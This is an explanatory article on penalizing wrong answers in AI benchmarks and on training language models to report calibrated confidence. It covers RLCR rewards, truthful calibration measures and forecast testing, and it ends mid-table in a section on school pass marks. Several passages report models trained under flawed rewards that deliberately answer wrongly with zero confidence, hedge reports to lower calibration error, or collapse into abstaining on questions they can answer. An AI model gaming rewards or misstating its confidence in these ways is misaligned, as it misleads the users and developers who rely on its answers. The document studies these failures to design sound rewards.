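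When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39%, but got about 49% wrong, for a score of about −10.

Scores have since risen sharply. In early November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the improvement since launch.

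The most accurate model still does not have the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 68%, which together with its score of 46 implies that it got 22% of the questions wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would rank ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point. In the spring, Artificial Analysis likewise ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third on the penalized score, with 20.

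Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, where lower is better. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. On its own, this measure rewards abstaining too much, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In results from before the October update, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the leaders on accuracy or the penalized score.

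Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to change, and at least one has. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index added AA-Omniscience and dropped MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

A benchmark of longer work can penalize errors without offering an option to abstain. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work with 120 tasks in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that is unsure of a detail does best to leave it out, unless a requirement depends on it. In that case leaving it out fails the requirement, so guessing can still score higher.

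## Training language models to state their confidence

Scores like these are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems, rewards each response, and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. For problems with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on how confident the model says it is, so an honest statement of confidence receives the same reward as a false claim of certainty.

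Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Higher rewards are better, and the model earns

- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right
- −c² if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which equals

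p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero only when c = p, so for any given answer, honest confidence has a strictly higher expected score than any other value of c. That expected score is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%.

### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

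Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They also trained models on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares the two rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Lower is better.

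| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, right/wrong reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right/wrong reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

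After training with the right/wrong reward, the model got 37% of HotpotQA answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. It would have had the same calibration error if it had claimed certainty every time. On the six other datasets, this training raised the calibration error above its original 0.40.

A model could also get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, but users then couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right. On HotpotQA, however, a model trained with RLCR stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for a model trained with the right/wrong reward.

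Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from its reward, although RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Adding the analysis to the model trained on right/wrong rewards lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

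A later paper, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports a larger drop in accuracy. Lee and Lee trained three models on maths with both rewards. On maths tests, RLCR reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 but lowered its accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and accuracy from 59.5% to 52.1%. Lee and Lee were testing RLCR as a rival to their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did.

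The reward gives the model no reason to sacrifice accuracy, since p² rises with p. If the losses are real, they are a failure of learning, meaning that training does not reach the desired behaviour even though that behaviour maximises the reward. In a failure of incentive, the reward is higher for undesirable behaviour, so better training would make the problem worse.

### Building the reward from thresholds

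The RLCR reward is also a sum of the coarse tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. In a test with confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Suppose a model states confidence c, and a scorer counts it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. Give the test at threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) and add up the results. A right answer earns

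∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × (−t/(1 − t)) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are the RLCR rewards. Although each test alone is proper but not strictly proper, their sum is strictly proper because it includes every threshold, as in Schervish's formula for rain forecasts.

The factor 2(1 − t) makes the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer equal to 2 at every threshold. Without the factor, the difference is 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the sum gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Karlsson and Lunander tried this marking scheme on their statistics students, but capped the largest penalty.

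In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the RLCR reward by averaging over equally likely thresholds. They used it to train Qwen3-4B on maths problems, then tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model got 39.5% right, with a calibration error of 0.18. A model trained on right/wrong rewards got 36.1% right, with a calibration error of 0.56.

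The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the model that Wu and colleagues had trained on maths had a calibration error of 0.46, down from 0.82 before training, which they compare with 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But their model got only 5.8% of the answers right, so with an error of 0.46 it was still far too confident.

The choice of weights can also bias a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Under RLCR, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 0.2. A reward that puts more weight on low thresholds penalizes understatement more, so a model unsure of its probability of being correct does better to err on the high side. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of such rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.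 Models trained with more weight on low thresholds were generally more overconfident, though all the rewards were strictly proper.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts, whereas a weather forecaster usually cannot change whether it rains. The model can make the prediction easy by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A reward that is strictly proper for confidence can therefore still encourage deliberately wrong answers.

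Used alone, the Brier penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. It gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model answers as well as it can and honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 if p = 0.3 and −0.09 if p = 0.9. Deliberate nonsense with zero confidence scores 0, which beats an honest attempt unless the model is certain to be right.

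Tan and colleagues found the conditions that rule this out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, the conditions are:

- At every probability p, a small change in stated confidence away from p must leave the expected reward unchanged, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0.
- As stated confidence rises, f must never fall and g must never rise.
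- As stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest confidence a best report, and the third removes the incentive to answer wrongly. The expected score for an honest report is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Under the first condition, the slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p), and under the second, this difference never shrinks as p rises. If the difference is not negative near p = 0, it is never negative, so a model cannot raise its expected score by lowering its own chance of being right.

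RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. The Brier penalty alone fails because a right answer given with zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one earns 0. Adding 1 for a right answer makes these rewards equal, but doubling the Brier penalty makes the right answer earn less again. Under the doubled penalty, an honest model with probability p of being right expects 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On those questions, it does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and earn 0. Adding the ordinary log score to the correctness reward also fails, because a right answer given with almost no confidence receives an enormous penalty.

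Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of threshold tests, plus a fixed amount for a right answer and another, no larger, for a wrong one. Threshold tests are safe because each one always rewards a right answer at least as much as a wrong one.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. In the table, the second column gives the probability of being right below which deliberate failure increases the expected reward, and the others give accuracy after training. HotpotQA questions are again missing some of their sources, and DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems.

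| Reward | Failing on purpose pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Brier penalty alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right/wrong minus twice the Brier penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right/wrong plus log score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
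| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | Never | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 29.2% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. This pattern fits an incentive to fail on questions the model would probably get wrong anyway. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

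A bad incentive does not always harm training. On BigMath, another maths dataset, accuracy on hard problems was almost the same with the doubled penalty (31.9%) as with the right/wrong reward (32.3%). Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards with this flaw and found no clear evidence that models exploited it. A developer who tested such a reward only on BigMath might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

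A good incentive does not guarantee good training either. The last reward in the table meets all the conditions, but accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was about 13 percentage points lower than under the right/wrong reward. Failing deliberately never increases the expected reward here, so the lower accuracy comes from a failure to learn.

### Confidence chosen from a fixed list

Models usually state confidence as a round figure, so in practice they choose from a finite list. Tan and colleagues prove that under any proper reward of this smooth form, either the nearest listed value above the true probability or the nearest one below it is a best report. If every threshold carries some weight, no other listed value does as well, because the expected reward rises as the stated value approaches the true probability from either side. If the true probability lies beyond either end of the list, the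 value at that end is best.

Under RLCR, the nearest value is best because the loss from misreporting is (c − p)², but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for every reward. Under the reward with c + ln(1 − c), a model choosing between 0.8 and 0.9 should switch to 0.9 when p reaches about 85.6%, rather than 85%. Under either reward, the stated figure represents a range of probabilities, as a rounded rain forecast does.

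Models can also use a coarser set of confidence values than the developer allows. A model that He and colleagues trained with RLCR gave every confidence to one decimal place, although the prompt allowed more. A user who asks to see only answers with at least 75% confidence then gets the same answers as one who asks for 80%. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves the report by at most 0.05, which lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0025, and training may not pick up that difference. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an extra reward for varied, fine-grained confidence values.

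### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A developer can state a confidence threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of asking it for a confidence. Models without special training follow such instructions loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

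Wu and colleagues tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-4B before turning to stated confidence. For each maths problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and told the model the scoring rule, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This rule creates the right incentive, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. But the model's rates of abstention and error hardly changed with the threshold. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, it abstained so often that its accuracy tended to fall below that of a model trained on right/wrong rewards. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

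He and colleagues found a more specific cause in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses abstain and the other four are wrong. Abstentions get a reward of 0, while wrong answers get −9 at a threshold of 0.9 and about −0.11 at a threshold of 0.1. In both cases, the algorithm converts these rewards to +1 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

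The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards, and a group whose responses all get the same reward provides no training signal. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

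Removing the division preserves the penalty but can let a few groups with high thresholds dominate training, because a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 loses 99 points. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which doesn't change when answering has a positive expected reward. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer starts at 9 and ends at 0.9, while the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.1.

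These changes produced the small model mentioned earlier, a version of Qwen3-4B that abstains more as the stated threshold rises. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. The same happened when they kept b at 1 throughout, perhaps because the penalties were then too small early in training. The failure that Wu and colleagues reported therefore came from how the algorithm processed the rewards.

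He and colleagues also compared their explicit-threshold method with RLCR. For RLCR, an external rule withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold t. They scored a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, then averaged over ten thresholds and eight benchmarks. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), but the explicit-threshold method scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). They trained each model only once, so these results aren't enough to tell which method is better.

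Neither method works well when the model cannot distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. On a version of SimpleQA, where the larger model could answer only about 8% of the questions correctly, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer averaged 37 percentage points below the stated threshold under both methods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a threshold reward gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its probability of success.

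### Collapse into abstention

Training with a penalty for errors can also teach a model to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even though the reward favours answering those questions.

In one of their simulated settings, a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the confidence threshold is 82%. If the model could tell the questions apart, it would answer only the easy ones and average 0.225 points per question. Answering everything averages −1.475, and abstaining on everything scores 0. A model that starts by answering nearly everything can therefore improve quickly by abstaining more on all questions, before it learns to separate them.

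As the probability of answering approaches zero, the model tries so few answers that training gives it almost no evidence that answering the easy questions would increase its reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the usual form of this penalty weakens by the same factor as the reward signal, so it can't be relied on to restore answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

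Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The decisions on different questions must depend on shared parts of the model, so that pressure to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones.
- Abstaining must be an action that the model takes during training.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using 500 that the model could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed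 within ten steps, stayed low for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered to an average of 0.65.

These runs did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so removing that step, as He and colleagues did, would not by itself prevent a collapse. But the division can cause further harm once answers become so rare that a group contains at most one. In a group of eight, it turns a lone right answer into +2.6 and a lone wrong answer into −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Training then reinforces answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the model learns to answer at confidences between 50% and 82%, even though the developer's reward makes abstaining the better choice there.

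Other projects have trained models with a penalty for errors without seeing a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that those projects' training questions were easy enough, on average, to make answering all of them worthwhile. Che and colleagues chose the question mixtures in their own experiments to meet the first condition, so the results show that collapse can happen but not how common it is.

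Their remedy is to require an answer and a confidence every time during training, and to apply the threshold only when people use the model. The model then keeps trying every question, so training keeps producing evidence. They use the RLCR reward but give 2 points for a right answer instead of 1. Under standard RLCR, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p². The slope of p² is close to zero when p is small, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains almost nothing from a slight improvement. The larger bonus rewards improvement from the start.

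With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of its written output, so these results don't show that the model would state the same confidence in words.

Che and colleagues also simulated a coarser reward by changing the Brier score so that all confidences below the threshold received the same reward. The changed score is still proper, so an honest forecaster would lose nothing under it, but it is no longer strictly proper. Training gave the model no signal within the flat range, and its confidence drifted to the threshold. Its decisions about when to answer were no better than with the full Brier score, and sometimes worse, even though a user who only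 wants to know whether to trust an answer would not need the missing detail.

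## Calibration error measured in bins

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a set of forecasts falls short of this. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. If bin b holds n_b of the N forecasts, the error is

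the sum over all bins of (n_b/N) × |average forecast in b − share of events in b that happened|.

A lower calibration error is better, and 0 is perfect. An equivalent calculation makes the incentives easier to see. For each bin, we sum the report minus the outcome (1 or 0) over all its events and take the absolute value. We then add these values across the bins and divide by N. Overestimates and underestimates therefore cancel within a bin but not between bins.

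### Two events and two bins

Suppose a forecaster believes two independent events have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the bins split at 0.5. Honest reports fall in separate bins, while reporting 0.5 for both puts the events in the same bin.

| First event | Second event | Probability | Error, honest reports | Error, 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | Happens | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Happens | Doesn't happen | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
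| Doesn't happen | Happens | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Expected error* | | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The misreport halves the expected error and does no worse than honest reporting under any outcome. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for all the earlier calibration measures they consider, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error.

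Expected calibration error can also reward exaggeration. A forecast alone in its bin contributes the absolute difference between the report r and the outcome. For a forecaster with belief p, this averages p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which is linear in r, so the best report is 0 or 1. In the example, reporting 0 and 1 would keep the events in separate bins and lower the expected error from 0.48 to 0.40.

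With more forecasts, hedging still lowers the error, but by less. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider n events whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With m bins, the honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/n), while a forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an error of order √(1/n). For 1,000 events and ten bins, these errors average about 0.03 and 0.01. With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error rises to about 0.10, because each bin then holds only ten events and chance affects its average more.

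### Cancelling an earlier miss

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can deliberately offset past errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which events come in blocks of three. In each block, the first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1.

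A strategic forecaster also starts with 0.5. If the first event happens, they report 0.5 for the second event, knowing that it won't happen. If the first event doesn't happen, they report the second honestly and give 0.5 for the third, knowing that it will happen. Either way, the block adds one event that happened and one that didn't to the 0.5 bin, so the calibration error is always zero. Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.013, because the coin tosses rarely split evenly. Yet the strategic forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

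The problem also arises when no outcomes are known in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues also studied smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually along the probability scale. For independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of events. A strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of that number, which grows much more slowly.

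### Measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if honest forecasts have the lowest expected error, which is what "proper" means for a score. They also want a measure to be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's average error per event shrinks towards zero as events accumulate, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, since an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 however many tosses there are.

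Their own measure averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the events, with each event included with probability one half. A forecaster can no longer rely on one error to cancel another, because a subset may contain only one of them. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor, so a misreport can still lower the expected error, but by at most that factor.

Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for forecasters who report on all the events before seeing any outcomes. They call it averaged two-bin calibration error, and low is good. For T events, the calculation is:

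- Pick an edge q between 0 and 1, and divide the reports into those below q and the rest.
- In each of the two bins, add up report minus outcome.
- Square the two totals, add the squares and divide by T².
- Average the result over all positions of q from 0 to 1.

Honesty is optimal because of the squaring, and would be even if q stayed fixed at 0.5. For independent events with probabilities p and reports r, the expected square of a bin's total is

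(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

The second term comes from luck. The variances of independent events add, so the luck terms have the same total however the forecaster divides the events between bins, and merging two bins does not help the forecaster. Honest reports make the first term zero in every bin, so no other reports can do better.

The usual squared version of binned calibration error lacks this property because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin, which gives chance less weight in larger bins. In the two-event example, reporting 0.5 for both events lowers the expected error under this version from 0.24 to 0.12. Giving every bin the same number of forecasts also solves the problem. Hartline and colleagues prove that undivided squared totals reward honesty as long as the choice of bins doesn't depend on the outcomes, and Lu and colleagues extend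 this result to questions with several possible answers.

Averaging over the edge does not by itself make honesty optimal, as the two-event example shows.

| Measure | Expected error, honest reports | Expected error, 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Totals without signs, edge at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Totals without signs, averaged over edges | 0.288 | 0.24 |
| Squared totals, edge at 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
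| Squared totals, averaged over edges | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Averaging narrows the gap in the second row because only a fifth of the edges, those between 0.4 and 0.6, separate the honest reports. The gap disappears only with squaring.

Averaging over bin edges makes the measure sound. Suppose a forecaster says 10% on half of all days and 30% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days in each half. With the edge fixed at 0.5, the two errors fall in the same bin and cancel, so the measured error is zero. An edge between 0.1 and 0.3 separates them, and the average includes those edges, so the averaged error is positive. Averaging also makes the measure continuous. Changing a report from 0.499 to 0.501 can change the error abruptly when the edge is fixed at 0.5, but it barely affects an average over all edges.

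The ties in the last two rows show that the measure is not strictly truthful when the forecaster knows which events are in the set. It becomes strictly truthful if the forecaster must choose a forecasting rule before a random sample of events is drawn. Suppose each of two events is equally likely to have a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Honest reporting has an expected error of 0.12. Reporting 0.5 for both raises it to 0.125, because the sample may contain two events with the same probability.

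### Why sequences rule out exact honesty

The proof for averaged two-bin error fails when forecasters see outcomes as they go, because they can then choose later bins based on earlier outcomes. In the three-event block, the strategic forecaster has an error of 0 and the honest one has 0.028.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the events are independent. Suppose 20 fair coin tosses are followed by 20 events that are certain to happen. If every toss comes up tails, which happens about once in a million times, the honest record has 20 reports of 0.5 for events that didn't happen and 20 correct reports of 1, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 for the certain events has 40 reports of 0.5, half of them for events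 that happened, which looks perfectly calibrated, so a measure that scores calibrated records better must score the misreport better.

This version of the argument assumes that the measure ignores the order of events. To remove the assumption, Gokul and colleagues change a typical calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, one event at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and they construct a forecasting problem in which a forecaster can avoid that rise by misreporting.

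Incentives to misreport that arise only in such rare cases can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which honesty is extremely close to optimal, and the possible proportional gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of events grows. To build these measures, they take an existing one, subtract an allowance for ordinary bad luck and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

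Some uses of calibration require more than completeness and soundness. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), Qiao and Zhao study measures for which a low error guarantees that people lose little by trusting the forecasts when making decisions. They prove that no measure with this guarantee can be exactly truthful for events in sequence, and offer a measure that is truthful up to a constant factor when events are independent.

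### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Adding a cutoff turns calibration error into a test, which a forecaster passes if the error is below the cutoff after many forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass. It describes a game in which Nature chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail.

A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't guarantee a small calibration error. An adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 0.5. Randomising makes the guarantee possible. The argument below follows *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, a later proof by Foster.

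The forecaster divides the scale into ten bins and announces the midpoint of one, such as 35% or 45%. If some bin is still empty, or its share of rainy days lies within its range, the forecaster uses that bin. Otherwise every bin has had too much or too little rain for its range. The lowest bin can't have had too little and the highest can't have had too much, so some bin with too much rain lies directly below one with too little. The forecaster chooses between these two at random.

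Suppose these bins are 30–40% and 40–50%. The lower bin has had 6 rainy days too many relative to their shared edge of 40%, and the upper bin has had 3 too few. The forecaster announces 35% with probability 1/3 and 45% with probability 2/3, so the bin with the larger error is less likely to be used. If it rains, either the lower bin's excess grows by 0.6 or the upper bin's shortfall shrinks by 0.6. The sum of the two squared errors starts at 45 and rises on average by only 0.36 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry.

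The squared errors grow by at most a fixed amount per day on average, so the errors themselves grow roughly as the square root of the number of days and shrink towards zero as a share of all days. In each bin that the forecaster uses frequently, the share of rainy days ends up close to the forecast, to within about the width of a bin. This works even if Nature knows the method, as long as it can't see the forecaster's random choice before setting the weather.

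Better tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster can pass a countable infinity of calibration tests at once. Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) generalises the result to any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and rarely fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

Sandroni's proof also uses a game, played between a forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to reveal the true probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and nearly always pass the test. The minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who can randomise does equally well when moving first. Some randomised forecasting method therefore passes with high probability, whatever the outcomes.

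A pass mark on the Brier score that fails ignorant forecasters also fails some informed ones. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so the pass mark must be below 0.25 to exclude them. It then also excludes an informed forecaster who correctly reports 0.5 for fair coin tosses.

Later authors found tests that ignorant forecasters can't pass, but these tests require more from the forecaster or assume more about the world. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that such tests exist but must use predictions that depend on data not yet seen. The forecaster has to state in advance what they would predict after various possible histories, instead of just giving tomorrow's probability each day.

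Limiting a forecaster's computing power can also make a test harder to fool. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) construct a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can reliably fool only by solving computationally hard problems.

Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* instead restricts the forecaster to a set of candidate probability laws and finds which sets allow a working test. For example, suppose it rains each day independently with the same unknown chance. The forecaster must name that chance at the start, and passes if the share of rainy days over 1,000 days is within five percentage points of the number named. A forecaster who knows the chance almost always passes, while one who picks a number at random passes at most about one time in ten. Sandroni's result doesn't apply because the forecaster can't adjust the forecast from day to day.

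### Calibration as a diagnosis

Calibration error is more useful for examining forecasts that people made for some other reward. When the analyst groups identical forecasts, the Brier score splits into two parts, calibration and refinement, and lower values are better for both. Calibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies for their groups. Refinement is the Brier score that would remain if each forecast were replaced by its group's observed frequency.

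Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration of 0 and a refinement of 0.25. Another says 80% on every rainy day and 20% on every dry day, for a calibration of 0.04 and a refinement of 0. The second forecaster is less calibrated but far more useful, and a user can correct the forecasts by reading 80% as 100% and 20% as 0%. Relabelling the first forecaster's forecasts in this way cannot improve them.

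In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) extend this split to every proper score and show that calibration measures what people lose by taking forecasts at face value. Suppose it rains on 45% of the days when the forecast is 35%. Alice should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 40%, but she trusts the forecast and leaves it at home. Her average loss on those days is 1.80. It would have been 1.55 if she had carried the umbrella, so the poor calibration adds 0.25 to her average loss.

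Developers who train language models with a Brier-based reward can use calibration error to check how well the training worked. But if they choose between models by calibration error, the incentive to hedge returns. Lu and colleagues found that the choice can also depend on the number of bins. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, after adjusting the models' confidence to improve calibration. Under the usual binned measures, more accurate versions of a model could look better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. Lu and colleagues' truthful measures gave much more stable rankings.

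With one of those measures, a classifier can lower its expected error by naming a less likely label, because it chooses the label whose probability it reports. The Brier penalty alone similarly rewards language models for deliberately wrong answers. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding a small penalty for wrong labels. They warn that their ranking results assume nearly calibrated models and may not hold for language models whose later training has left their stated confidence far from their accuracy.

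## School tests with a pass mark

A pass mark can distort how teachers divide their effort, just as a cutoff can distort what forecasters report. Under the US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, each state tested pupils in reading and maths, set a score that counted as proficient, and judged schools by the share of pupils who reached it. Schools that kept missing the target for that share faced sanctions. A change in a pupil's score therefore affected the school's result only if it crossed the cutoff.

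Suppose a teacher has six spare hours to tutor three pupils for a test with a pass mark of 60. Without tutoring, their expected scores are 40, 57 and 80, and luck on the day gives each score a standard deviation of 5. Each hour of tutoring raises a pupil's expected score by 1 point.

| Expected score without extra help | Chance of passing | Chance of passing after six extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
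| 57 | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| 80 | 99.997% | over 99.999% |

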